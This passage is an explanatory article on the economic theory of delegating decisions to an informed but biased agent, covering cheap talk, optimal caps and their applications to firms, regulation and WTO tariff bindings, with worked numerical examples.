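# Optimal delegation to an informed but biased agent

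## What is the problem of delegating to an expert who wants something different?

Delegation theory is a branch of economics about how much freedom to give a decision-maker who knows more than the person in charge but has somewhat different aims. The principal holds the right to decide, and the agent is the better-informed party. The theory concerns cases where the principal cannot use money to influence the agent and can only choose which actions to permit. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) lists applications that include regulating firms, limiting tariffs, setting fiscal rules for governments and certifying quality. The same questions arise inside an AI company, where one person must judge whether a new model is safe to release and another must decide how far to trust that judgment.

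### Headquarters and the factory

In the early 1970s the economist Bengt Holmström worked as a corporate planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. The company had built a huge mathematical model to help top management allocate investment funds, and Holmström went round the factories collecting data for it. As Holmström (2016) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the people there wanted to know which numbers would secure the money for their own plans. After some months he no longer trusted the data and suggested giving up the project. The staff who knew most about what an investment was worth also stood to gain from the answer.

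In a simple example, a company's headquarters (the principal) delegates an investment decision to the manager of one factory (the agent). The action is the sum invested. The state is the strength of local demand, which determines the right sum and which only the manager observes. The manager likes running a large plant, and so in every state wants to invest more than headquarters would if it knew the same facts. That difference is the agent's bias, written b. If demand justifies 5 million euros and the manager would like 6 million, b is 1 million. This bias is a disagreement about aims, so it would remain even if the two shared all their information.

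Headquarters could fix the sum itself, but then it wouldn't use the manager's knowledge. It could let the manager spend any amount, which economists call full delegation. Or it could permit some sums and forbid others, such as by allowing anything up to 7 million. The permitted actions are called the delegation set, and the freedom they leave the manager is called discretion.

Holmström then took up the general question in his Stanford dissertation, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*. A footnote in Holmström (1979) says it was submitted in December 1977, while Holmström's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) dates the doctorate to 1978, so citations use either year. *On The Theory of Delegation* followed as a Northwestern University working paper, which later authors date to 1980. A chapter with the same title appeared in 1984 in *Bayesian Models in Economic Theory*, edited by Marcel Boyer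 and Richard Kihlstrom. According to *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023), the 1980 paper considers a single agent who chooses from a bounded interval and gives conditions under which a best policy for the principal exists.

### What the model assumes

In the standard model, the agent knows the state exactly without having to work to learn it, while the principal knows only how likely each state is. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, study an agent who starts out ignorant and has to make an effort to learn the state. Discretion then has a benefit that the standard model leaves out: it motivates the agent to learn the state, because an agent with no say over the decision has little reason to do so.

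The model assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias. Headquarters cannot see local demand, but it can predict what the manager would do in each possible state under any permitted range of sums, and it needs these predictions to compare ranges. One extension of *Delegation without Priors* (2026) relaxes this strong assumption. There, the principal knows only that the bias lies between zero and an upper limit, not how it varies with the state. A principal who wants the best worst-case guarantee should then use the same rule as if the bias were always at the limit.

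Delegation helps the principal only if the agent's favourite action changes with the state. A manager who wants the largest possible plant whatever the demand will spend the most that headquarters permits, so headquarters learns nothing and gains nothing from offering a range of sums. Hu and Lei (2022) make the general point in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*: if the agent's preferences do not depend on the state, no interval of permitted actions reveals the agent's information. Delegation relies on the aims that the agent and principal share. The ordinary biased manager, for example, wants to spend too much but, like headquarters, wants to spend less when the market is weak.

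In this problem, payments cannot depend on what the agent says or does, a restriction that Amador and colleagues treat as its defining feature. The restriction needs some defence, because charging a price is the obvious remedy for a manager who asks for too much. At Ahlstrom, Holmström proposed that factories pay for the funds they borrowed, at a price that came at least partly from something like a market, and he describes the proposal as a failure. His later work suggests why. Employees have several duties, some easy to measure and some hard, and strong rewards for the measurable ones pull effort away from the rest or invite manipulation. His example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where branch managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Firms therefore rely heavily on fixed pay combined with rules about what employees may do. Holmström's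 argument concerns effort rather than private information, but it explains why an organisation might use permissions even when prices seem simpler in theory. Outside firms, such payments are often ruled out because paying an official according to their decision would be bribery.

Finally, the principal can commit. Headquarters announces the delegation set in advance and sticks to it, even when it would rather not. Suppose headquarters has permitted any sum, knows that b is 1 million, and sees the manager choose 6 million. It can infer that 5 million is right, and it would like to cut the budget to that amount. A manager who expects the cut will ask for 7 million, headquarters will anticipate that too, and soon the request no longer indicates a definite sum. What remains is cheap talk, which is costless and uncheckable advice to a principal who keeps the decision. Dessein showed in *Authority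 and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a principal does better to hand over control than to rely on such advice, so long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Alonso and Matouschek work out in *Relational delegation* (2007) what a principal with only some power to commit should do.

The principal must also be able to see the action and block a forbidden one, and the agent must be unable to leave, though both conditions usually go unstated. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) drops the second condition and gives the agent outside options.

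### Why every reporting rule is a menu

Headquarters might hope to do better than a list of permitted sums by asking the manager for a forecast or a request, then applying a formula designed to correct the answer for the manager's bias.

Suppose headquarters announces that it will grant 80 per cent of any request up to 10 million and reject anything larger. A manager who wants 6 million asks for 7.5 million and gets 6 million. A manager who wants 9 million asks for 10 million and gets 8 million. The rule is therefore equivalent to letting the manager spend any sum up to 8 million. Or suppose headquarters asks whether demand is weak or strong, and grants 3 million for "weak" and 8 million for "strong". The manager is in effect choosing between those two sums. A manager who dislikes a shortfall as much as an equal excess will answer "strong" whenever he or she wants more than 5.5 million, the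 midpoint.

Any reporting rule attaches an action to every message the agent might send. Let D be the set of these actions. Nobody pays or punishes the agent for the message itself, so an agent who knows the rule sends a message that leads to the action in D he or she likes best. In every state, the principal therefore gets the same result that he or she would get from offering D as a delegation set. Conversely, the principal can turn any delegation set into a reporting rule by asking the agent to name an action in it. Ball and Gao note this equivalence, and Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, start from it, treating the design of a contract without payments as the choice of a set.

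That leaves one unknown. Write s for the state, a for the action, and u with a subscript P or A for the payoff of the principal or the agent. The principal's problem, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states in one line, is then to

choose D to maximise E[u_P(a_D(s), s)], where a_D(s) is the action in D that maximises u_A(a, s).

E stands for the average over states, weighted by how likely each one is. Many papers write the same problem in another form, in which the principal asks the agent to report the state and promises an action for each report, subject to the condition that the agent never gains by lying. In every state, the agent must then like the promised action at least as much as the actions promised for other states, so the agent is again picking a favourite from a fixed collection. Amador and colleagues point out that, under the usual assumptions about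 preferences, the action can then never fall as the state rises, so headquarters cannot arrange for the manager to invest less in a better market.

The equivalence covers only rules that assign a definite action to each message. A principal could instead respond to some messages with a lottery over actions, which can act as a substitute for a fine. If the agent's loss is the square of the distance between the action and the agent's ideal, a lottery adds its variance to that loss, so the principal could discourage large requests by making their outcomes random. But a principal with the same kind of loss bears the same extra loss. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* notes that most of the literature rules lotteries out, and Ball and Gao cite Kováč and Mylovanov (2009), who give conditions under which lotteries cannot help.

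### Lost information against lost control

Most of the theory's results are easiest to see in one example, which Ball and Gao call the uniform–quadratic–constant setting. The state s is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The principal wants the action a to equal the state and loses (a − s)². The agent wants the action to equal the state plus b, where b > 0, and loses (a − s − b)². In the factory example, 0 is no investment and 1 is 10 million euros, so a bias of 1 million euros is b = 0.1. Some papers, such as *Random Cap* (2026), instead set the agent's ideal action equal to the state and the principal's ideal b below it, which changes the formulas but not the conflict.

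The problem is difficult because the principal cannot use payments. If the principal could charge the agent 2b for each unit of action, in money that the agent values on the same scale as the loss, the agent would minimise (a − s − b)² + 2ba. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(a − s − b) + 2b = 0, or a = s, which is what the principal wants in every state. The principal would not need to know the state to set this price.

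Now take the two extremes. With no discretion, the principal fixes a single action in advance. The best choice is the average state, 1/2, and the expected loss is

∫₀¹ (1/2 − s)² ds = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

This number is the variance of the state, and it measures the principal's loss from ignoring what the agent knows. It does not depend on the agent's bias, because the agent decides nothing.

With full delegation, the agent takes action s + b in every state. The action moves one-for-one with the state but is always too high by b, so the principal always loses b². This loss from giving up control does not depend on how uncertain the principal is about the state.

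The two losses are equal when b² = 1/12, or b is about 0.289. For the factory, where the investment could be anything up to 10 million, that means a manager who wants to invest 2.89 million more than headquarters does. Full delegation is better than a fixed budget when the bias is smaller than this, and worse when it is larger. At b = 0.1, the loss from full delegation is 0.01, about an eighth of the loss from a fixed action. At b = 0.2 it is 0.04, still less than half. At b = 0.4 it is 0.16, nearly twice the loss from a fixed action.

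This comparison does not require the state to be uniform. For any distribution, a principal with squared losses loses the variance of the state by fixing the best single action and b² by letting the agent choose, so full delegation is better whenever the bias is smaller than the state's standard deviation. The size of the bias matters mainly relative to the principal's uncertainty. A modest bias is a good reason to keep control of a routine decision, but a poor one when the right answer could lie almost anywhere.

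The agent prefers full delegation to a fixed action at every level of bias, so the principal learns nothing from that preference. The agent's expected loss is zero under full delegation and 1/12 + b² under the fixed action, where 1/12 comes from the lost information and b² from the disagreement. When b is below 0.289, the principal also prefers full delegation. Above that level, the principal prefers the fixed action, and the two disagree about who should decide.

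The averages also don't show how the loss varies with the state. The fixed action gives the principal no loss when the state is 1/2 and a loss of 0.25 at either end of the range, whereas full delegation gives the same loss in every state. With b = 0.2, the fixed action is better only in states between 0.3 and 0.7. The principal cannot switch between the two according to the state, because only the agent sees it, but can offer the agent sets of actions other than a single point or the whole line. A cap on the agent's choice, set at the right height, does better on average than either arrangement for any bias below 1/2.

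## What can be learned by asking for advice and keeping the decision?

A principal who is reluctant to hand over a decision can still ask the expert for advice. In the factory example, headquarters could ask the manager how strong demand is and then set the budget itself, without promising how it will respond to each answer. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a biased expert can convey through such cheap talk.

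### Why the expert has to be vague

Headquarters cannot take exact reports at face value, since a manager who expects a cut asks for more. However small the bias is, the manager always gains by exaggerating a little.

Crawford and Sobel therefore look for an equilibrium, in which the manager sends whichever message leads to the action the manager prefers, and headquarters infers correctly from each message and takes the action best for itself. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, gives a short proof, shown below for the standard example, that only a few different actions can occur in such an equilibrium.

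Any two actions that headquarters sometimes chooses are at least 2b apart. In some state s*, the manager likes the two equally. The manager prefers the lower action in weaker states and the higher one in stronger states, so headquarters can infer from a message that leads to the lower action that the state is at most s*. The lower action is therefore also at most s*. With squared losses, the manager likes both actions equally in state s* only if the manager's ideal, s* + b, lies halfway between them. This halfway point is at least b above the lower action, and the higher action is the same distance above the halfway point.

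Only a limited number of actions that far apart fit between 0 and 1, and headquarters chooses each one in response to an unbroken range of states. Whatever words the manager uses, headquarters learns only which of a few intervals contains the state. The advice can be honest only if it is vague, because vagueness rules out small exaggerations. Claiming the next interval up would move the budget a lot, often further than the manager wants.

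### How long the intervals are

Let the boundaries between intervals be s₁, s₂ and so on, with s₀ = 0 and s_N = 1. A principal who knows only that the state lies in some interval does best to choose its midpoint. A manager whose state is exactly on a boundary must like the midpoints on either side equally, since otherwise managers just beside the boundary would switch messages. So s_n + b must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

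s_n + b = (s_{n−1} + 2s_n + s_{n+1})/4.

Rearranging gives

s_{n+1} − s_n = (s_n − s_{n−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, so the manager's advice is fairly precise when demand is weak and gets vaguer as demand rises. This makes sense for someone who is always tempted to overstate demand.

If the lowest interval has length w, the N lengths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, the largest possible number of intervals is the largest integer N for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

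To find the principal's loss, note that the expected squared miss within an interval of length L is L²/12, and that the state falls in that interval with probability L. The loss is therefore the sum of L³/12 over all the intervals. The n-th interval has length 1/N + 2b(2n − N − 1), and adding up the cubes gives

loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the principal would lose if the N intervals were equally long. The second is the additional loss that arises because they are unequal.

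At b = 0.2, at most two intervals are possible, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.8 is below 1 but 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.2 = 2.4 is not. The lowest interval has length 0.1, so the manager can say only whether the right budget is below or above 1 million euros. Headquarters invests 0.5 million if the manager says "below" and 5.5 million if the manager says "above". When the right budget is exactly 1 million, the manager wants 3 million, halfway between the two investments. The loss is 1/48 + 0.04, or about 0.061, compared with 0.083 if headquarters ignores the manager.

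Two intervals are possible only if 4b is below 1, so the advice carries no information once b reaches 1/4. Headquarters therefore learns nothing from a manager who wants to invest 2.5 million more than it does, even though both would invest more in a strong market than in a weak one.

Even a small bias makes advice much less precise. At b = 0.01, a disagreement of only 100,000 euros, the manager's advice can distinguish just seven intervals. The lowest is about 230,000 euros wide and the highest about 2.6 million.

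These figures describe the most informative equilibrium, and there are always others. If headquarters expects meaningless advice and ignores it, the manager has no reason to make it meaningful. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions that the standard example meets, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, at least before the expert learns the state. Wolitzky describes a later argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting that equilibrium. At b = 0.2, if headquarters ignored all advice and invested 5 million, a manager facing no demand, who wants only 2 million, would rather admit the truth and get nothing. Headquarters would seem to have little reason to doubt this admission, since the manager is known to exaggerate. In the two-interval equilibrium, the same manager gets 0.5 million and prefers that to getting nothing. Advice still has the drawback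 that the two sides may fail to coordinate. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) contrasts this with delegation, which has only one outcome.

Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist, but they repaired the proof and the theorem still holds.

### Why delegation usually beats advice

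When the manager only advises, headquarters invests the right amount on average, because it expects the manager to exaggerate and corrects for it. It still loses information, whereas under full delegation it would lose control. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) splits the principal's loss into these two parts.

In the standard example, full delegation gives the principal a loss of b². When advice distinguishes two or more intervals, the second term of its loss formula is at least b² and the first term is positive, so full delegation is better whenever advice conveys anything. Once b reaches 0.25, advice conveys nothing, and the choice is again between full delegation and a fixed budget, with full delegation better until b reaches 0.289. A principal who can hand over control therefore never has a reason to rely on plain advice in this example.

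Keeping the final say does the most harm, relative to delegating, when the principal and the expert nearly agree. For small b, the loss from advice is about b/3, which shrinks much more slowly than the loss from delegation, b². At b = 0.01, the principal loses 0.0033 with advice and 0.0001 with delegation, about 33 times less.

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* extends the comparison beyond this example, provided the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. If headquarters knows that the right budget lies within a range 4 million euros wide rather than 10 million, a disagreement of 1 million counts as b = 0.25 instead of 0.1. Dessein also finds cases where the principal should delegate to an intermediary rather than the expert, and shows that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal.

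The expert prefers delegation too. The expert's expected loss is zero under full delegation, but under advice it equals the principal's loss plus b², a total of about 0.10 at b = 0.2. The expert gains nothing on average from a tendency to exaggerate, because the principal discounts the advice.

This assumes that headquarters keeps its promise not to step in. If the manager expects headquarters to break that promise, the manager is again only giving advice.

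### Making advice more informative

A principal who cannot give up control may still be able to learn more from the agent, for example by making communication less reliable. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives an example with b = 0.1, where plain advice distinguishes two intervals and gives a loss of 0.0308. In an equivalent version, one message in 126 gets lost. The manager stays silent if the right budget is below 0.4 million euros, sends one message if it is between 0.4 and 3.2 million, and sends another if it is higher.

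When headquarters hears nothing, it cannot tell whether demand is very weak or a message was lost, so it invests 1 million rather than 0.2 million. That is closer to what a manager with very weak demand wants, so such a manager is now willing to stay silent. If messages were never lost, a manager near the 0.4 million boundary would claim to be in the middle interval. Headquarters can now distinguish three intervals instead of two, and its loss falls to 0.03, even counting the cases where a message is lost.

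A neutral mediator can produce the same effect on purpose, by garbling what the expert says before passing on a recommendation that the principal is free to ignore. A bound in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) implies that no such mediator can bring the loss below b(1−b)/3 in the standard example. Blume and colleagues show that the right amount of noise reaches this bound. Noise also makes advice informative for every b between 1/4 and 1/2, where plain advice is uninformative. The formula implies that the best mediated advice beats full delegation once b is above 1/4.

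A longer conversation sometimes works as well as a mediator. Wolitzky describes an example by Krishna and Morgan, again with b = 0.1. The manager first says whether the right budget is above 2 million euros. If it is, the two sides draw lots, and with probability 5/9 the manager gets to say whether it is also above 4 million. Otherwise the conversation ends and headquarters invests 6 million. A manager at the 2 million boundary wants 3 million and would get it if the conversation continued, but the risk of getting 6 million makes reporting weak demand and getting 1 million just as attractive. The principal's loss is 0.03, the same as with the best mediator. According to Goltsman and colleagues, conversation matches mediation only when the conflict is low, and Wolitzky puts the limit at b = 1/8.

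In arbitration, unlike in mediation, both sides commit to accept the third party's decision. An arbitrator who assigns a definite action to each report is offering the expert a delegation set, for the same reason that every reporting rule is equivalent to a menu.

The principal can achieve more by limiting its own later choices. Kolotilin and colleagues study a principal who can rule out some actions in advance but cannot promise which of the rest it will take. In their example, a university commits to either granting tenure or dismissing the candidate at the end of a trial period, hears the department's recommendation, and then decides for itself. Because it has ruled out compromises, such as higher pay without tenure, it cannot respond to an enthusiastic department by granting slightly less than the department asked for.

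With squared losses and two retained actions, their solution is to keep 1/4 + b² and 3/4 − b². At b = 0.2, headquarters would limit itself to investing either 2.9 million or 7.1 million. The manager recommends the larger sum whenever the right budget is above 3 million. Headquarters then estimates that 6.5 million would be best, and it follows the recommendation because 7.1 million is much closer to that than 2.9 million is. It could also sustain three choices, of 1, 5 and 9 million, but they are so poorly placed that the loss would rise from 0.039 to 0.043.

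The principal's expected losses under these arrangements are:

| Arrangement | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action, no advice | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Plain advice | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Best mediated advice | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.070 |
| Principal limits its own choices | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Full delegation | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |

Noise and mediation help most when the bias b is large. Limiting one's own choices beats plain advice whenever b is below 1/2, and it beats full delegation whenever b is above about 0.197.

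### When the expert knows less, or the principal knows less about the expert

The standard example gives the expert perfect information, but advice can be better when the expert knows less. Suppose that b = 0.1 and the manager learns only which of five equal bands, each 2 million euros wide, contains the right budget. A manager who learns that it is between 4 and 6 million expects 5 million to be right and wants 6 million. An honest report leads to a budget of 5 million, and claiming the next band up leads to 7 million. Both are 1 million away from what the manager wants, so exaggerating gains nothing. The principal's loss is 0.2²/12, or about 0.0033, a third of the loss from delegating to a fully informed manager. Kolotilin and colleagues report the same ratio for small biases when the principal designs the expert's information optimally, a problem that Ivanov studied. This is difficult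 in practice because headquarters has to control what the manager finds out, and a manager who secretly learns more will be tempted to exaggerate again.

Advice can also improve when the decision-maker is unsure whether the expert knows anything. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Austen-Smith in which the expert may be uninformed and can send a message only if informed. Silence may then come from an uninformed expert or from an informed one who chose not to speak, so it is ambiguous in the same way as a lost message. As a result, advice remains informative at some levels of bias where it would otherwise convey nothing.

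They also summarise work by Morgan and Stocken on a principal who is unsure of the expert's bias. In some equilibria, an expert who shares the principal's aims can reveal low states exactly, but not high ones. For example, if a manager might be biased upwards, a report of weak demand is believable, but a report of strong demand could come from either an honest manager or one who is exaggerating.

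The ranking of delegation above advice also depends on how easily the principal can correct for the bias. In the standard example, headquarters only needs to subtract b from what the manager wants. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study decisions with many possible actions whose consequences are largely unknown to the principal, so learning about one good action does little to help the principal adjust it. They find an equilibrium in which the expert's advice leads to exactly the outcome the expert would choose with full authority, so the principal gains no control by keeping the decision.

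## How much freedom should the expert get?

Because the manager in the factory example always wants to invest too much, the natural limit on delegation is a cap on investment. A floor would only raise investment in weak markets, where it is already too high.

### The best cap

Suppose headquarters permits any investment up to c. The manager wants s + b, so the cap makes no difference in states below c − b, and the principal loses b² there, as under full delegation. In higher states the manager invests c and the principal loses (c − s)². The expected loss is

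L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫_{c−b}^{1} (c − s)² ds = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

Lowering the cap a little reduces investment in every state above c − b. In states between c − b and c the manager was overshooting, so the change helps. In states above c the investment was already too low, so the change hurts. The derivative of the loss is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when these two ranges of states are equally long. The best cap is therefore c = 1 − b, and putting it into the formula gives

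loss = b² − 4b³/3.

At b = 0.2 the cap is 8 million euros, and it binds whenever the right budget is above 6 million. The manager then invests 8 million, which is correct if the right budget is 8 million but 2 million too little if it is 10 million. The right budget averages 8 million across the states in which the cap binds. Amador and Bagwell (2013) show in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* that, much more generally, the action under the best interval is right on average where the cap binds.

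The cap binds with probability 2b. At b = 1/2 it always binds, because the manager wants to invest 5 million even when there is no demand. The manager then has no discretion and invests 5 million in every state, as under the fixed budget.

According to Ball and Gao, Holmström proved that an interval is the best delegation set in the standard example, so headquarters cannot do better with a more complicated set. Kováč and Mylovanov's conditions also hold in that example, so lotteries cannot improve on the cap either.

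### What the cap is worth

The principal's expected losses are:

| Arrangement | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discretion | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Advice | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Full delegation | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Best cap | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

The cap removes a share 4b/3 of the loss from full delegation. At b = 0.1 that is only 13 per cent, so a principal who nearly agrees with the expert gives up little by setting no limit. At b = 0.3 it is 40 per cent. Advice from a manager with this larger bias is worthless, and full delegation is worse than a fixed budget, but delegation with a cap of 7 million reduces the loss by about a third relative to the fixed budget. Headquarters benefits from what the manager knows about weak markets, because the manager's investment rises from 3 to 7 million as the right budget rises from 0 to 4 million. Above that,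 investment stays at 7 million.

The manager also prefers the cap to an advisory role. Under the best cap, the manager's expected loss is 8b³/3, which is 0.021 at b = 0.2. If the manager only advises and headquarters decides, the manager's expected loss at the same b is about 0.10.

Headquarters does not have to get the cap exactly right. At b = 0.2, lowering the cap from 8 million to 7 million raises the loss from 0.029 to about 0.032, and raising the cap to 9 million increases the loss to about 0.031. For any b up to 1/3, solving L(c) = b² shows that a cap of 1 − 2b is exactly as good as no cap, and that every higher cap that ever binds is better. At b = 0.2, headquarters would therefore have to lower the cap to 6 million before it did as badly as with no cap.

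### When the bias varies with the state

A manager's bias may depend on the market. An empire-builder might agree with headquarters on what to do in a boom and disagree only on what to do in a slump. Alonso and Matouschek solve this problem in *Optimal delegation*. They keep the principal's squared loss but allow any smooth distribution of states and any bias that varies continuously with the state, including one that changes direction. The agent's loss only has to be symmetric around his or her ideal action.

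Write y_P(s) and y_A(s) for the actions that the principal and the agent want in state s, and F(s) for the probability that the state is at most s. It is convenient to label the states so that y_A rises along a straight line. Alonso and Matouschek's analysis uses two functions, the effective backward bias T and the effective forward bias S:

T(s) = F(s) × (y_A(s) − E[y_P(z) | z ≤ s])

S(s) = (1 − F(s)) × (y_A(s) − E[y_P(z) | z ≥ s])

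The first expectation is the action the principal would choose after learning only that the state is at most s. T is the agent's ideal action in state s minus that action, multiplied by the probability that the state is at most s. S is defined the same way, with "at least s" in place of "at most s".

These functions measure what the principal gains or loses by adding an option. Suppose headquarters permits one sum and considers permitting a higher one as well. The manager will switch to the higher sum in all states above some state s, where y_A(s) lies halfway between the two sums. With squared losses, the switch changes the principal's expected loss by

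2 × (distance between the sums) × S(s),

so the higher option is worth adding when S(s) is negative. By the same reasoning, adding a lower option reduces the loss by 2 × (distance) × T(s), so it is worth adding when T(s) is positive.

For example, if b = 0.2 and the budget is fixed at 5 million, headquarters' loss is 0.083. If headquarters also permits 9 million, the manager switches to it when he or she wants more than 7 million, which happens when the right budget is above 5 million. S(0.5) is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.75) = −0.025 and the distance between the two budgets is 0.4, so the loss falls by 0.02, to 0.063.

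The test for whether delegation has any value follows from this. The principal gains from offering a choice if and only if there is some state s in which

E[y_P(z) | z ≤ s] < y_A(s) < E[y_P(z) | z ≥ s].

Delegation beats the best fixed action if there is a state s in which the agent's ideal action lies between what the principal would choose knowing only that the state is at most s and what they would choose knowing only that it is at least s. If there is no such state, adding any option to the best fixed action raises the principal's loss or leaves it unchanged. In the standard example, where the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent's ideal is s + b, the condition is s/2 < s + b < (1 + s)/2. The first inequality always holds for an upward bias, and the second holds in states below 1 − 2b. Such states exist only if b is below 1/2, so delegation keeps some value up to that bias,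 which is twice the level at which plain advice becomes worthless.

### When an interval is best

T also determines whether the principal should leave a gap. Suppose headquarters permits 4 and 6 million but nothing in between. The benefit of having the lower sum available depends on T at a single state, where the manager wants 5 million. If headquarters fills the gap with many closely spaced sums, the benefit depends instead on the average of T over the states where the manager wants between 4 and 6 million. When T is convex (its graph curves upwards), its average over a range is at least as high as its value at the midpoint, so filling the gap never hurts.

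Amador and Bagwell's *Supplement to “The Theory of Optimal Delegation”* (2013) restates Alonso and Matouschek's exact result. An interval with both a floor and a cap is optimal if and only if there are two states, s_L below s_H, such that:

- T is convex between s_L and s_H, so that no gap helps;
- S is zero at s_H and never negative above it, so that no higher option is worth adding;
- T is zero at s_L and never positive below it, so that no lower option is worth adding.

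The floor is the agent's ideal action in state s_L, and the cap is the agent's ideal action in s_H. If the agent always wants too much, the last condition no longer applies and only the cap remains. In the standard example, T(s) = s²/2 + bs is convex, and S(s) = (1 − s)(s − 1 + 2b)/2 reaches zero at s = 1 − 2b. The agent's ideal action in that state is 1 − b, the same cap as before.

If the bias is constant but the states are not equally likely, the second derivative of T is f(s) + b f′(s), where f is the probability density of the state. An interval is therefore best as long as the density's proportional rate of decline, as the state rises, stays below 1/b. For a bias of 1 million euros, this allows the density to fall by up to about 63 per cent with each extra million. If it falls faster, a gap in the permitted choices can be better than an interval. When the manager's ideal lies in the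 lower half of the gap, he or she chooses less than the ideal, which corrects the bias. When it lies in the upper half, he or she chooses more, which worsens the bias. The gap can therefore help if the lower states are much more likely.

Martimort and Semenov (2006) had already given a sufficient condition for intervals to be optimal when the bias is constant. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* describes their setting as one with a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. Uniform, normal and exponential densities are all log-concave. With such a density, the rate of decline stays within the limit at every state below the one where the best cap starts to bind, so the cap is optimal however large the constant bias is.

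Alonso and Matouschek state in *Relational delegation* that a cap is optimal for any smooth distribution when the bias is small enough. In the remaining cases, T is not convex where it matters, and the principal may want to forbid options in the middle.

### How discretion responds to bias and uncertainty

For a constant bias, Ball and Gao give the rule for the best cap as

s_H + b = E[z | z ≥ s_H].

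The left side is the cap, and the right side is the average right action in the states where the cap binds. A larger bias lowers the cap. Ball and Gao find that when the bias varies by state, raising it in every state also lowers the cap. This is one form of the ally principle, the claim that principals should delegate more to agents whose aims are closer to their own.

The manager should generally get more freedom when headquarters is more uncertain about the right budget. If the right budget could be anything from 0 to 10 million and the bias is 1 million, the manager chooses between 1 and 9 million. If headquarters knows that the right budget is between 3 and 7 million, then with the same bias the cap is 6 million and the manager chooses between 4 and 6 million. The width of the range the manager uses equals the width of headquarters' uncertainty minus twice the bias.

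The best height for the cap depends only on the states in which the cap binds. If weak markets become harder to predict while the odds among strong markets stay the same, the cap should not move. A cap can also beat both full delegation and a fixed action when those two are equally good. This happens, for example, when the state follows a normal distribution and the bias equals one standard deviation. The best cap is then about half a standard deviation above the mean, and it binds about two-thirds of the time.

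All this requires the principal to know how likely each state is. *Delegation without Priors* shows that if the principal knows nothing about these odds and wants to limit the loss in the worst state, no fixed cap improves on the two extremes.

A strongly biased expert may still deserve some freedom when there are several decisions to make. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers two decisions with independent uniform states and the same bias in each. When the bias is 1/2 or more, separate rules would leave the agent no freedom, but a joint budget is optimal and leaves the agent considerable freedom. In the factory example, headquarters would give a manager of two plants a total of 10 million and let the manager divide it. The manager wants too much for both plants but is not biased between them, so the difference between the two investments is what headquarters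 would want. The expected loss per plant is 1/24, or about 0.042. That is half the loss from fixing each plant's budget, and it does not grow with the bias.

### Capping a monopolist's prices

Alonso and Matouschek apply their results to a monopolist that knows its costs better than its regulator does. Economists had usually assumed that the regulator could tax or subsidise the firm based on the costs it reports. The law often forbids this, and the regulator can then only choose which prices to permit.

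In a simple example, demand falls steadily as the price rises and reaches zero at 10 euros, and the firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 euros. A regulator who wants to maximize the total benefit to consumers and the firm would like the price to equal the cost, but the firm's most profitable price is halfway between its cost and 10 euros. The firm's bias, which is the gap between these two prices, is 5 euros when its cost is zero and 3 euros when its cost is 4 euros. The best rule is a price cap of 2 euros, the average cost. Even the lowest-cost firm would like to charge 5 euros, so the firm always charges the cap. It would have real freedom if costs tended to be higher, for example if the average cost were above 5 euros.

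With a cap of 2 euros, the firm loses money whenever its cost exceeds the cap, which is half the time. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, point out that Alonso and Matouschek's solution has this weakness because it does not let the firm leave the market. If the firm can leave, a cap of 2 euros would shut it down half the time, and the best cap in this example rises to 4 euros, at which the firm always stays in the market. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk show that with linear demand and a single-peaked distribution of costs, a price cap is still optimal when the firm can exit, but it is higher than when the firm must stay. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* similarly finds that in the constant-bias model, an agent with better outside options gets more discretion.

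### Why trade agreements cap tariffs

Squared losses describe many real conflicts poorly, and Amador and Bagwell extend the conditions for interval delegation to a much wider class of preferences. One of their results, whose conditions are easy to check, applies when the agent always wants too high an action. A cap is then optimal if higher states are at least as likely as lower ones, the agent's payoff is never more than twice as sharply curved as the principal's, and the rule for the best cap has a solution inside the range of states.

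They use it to explain why members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agree on maximum tariffs, called "bound" tariffs, instead of exact ones. Many countries charge less than their maximum. In the model, two governments negotiate before either knows how much pressure its import-competing industries will later apply. The principal is the pair of governments, who want the highest joint welfare. The agent is the importing government, which later learns the pressure and sets its tariff. It ignores the harm to the exporting country, so it is biased towards high tariffs.

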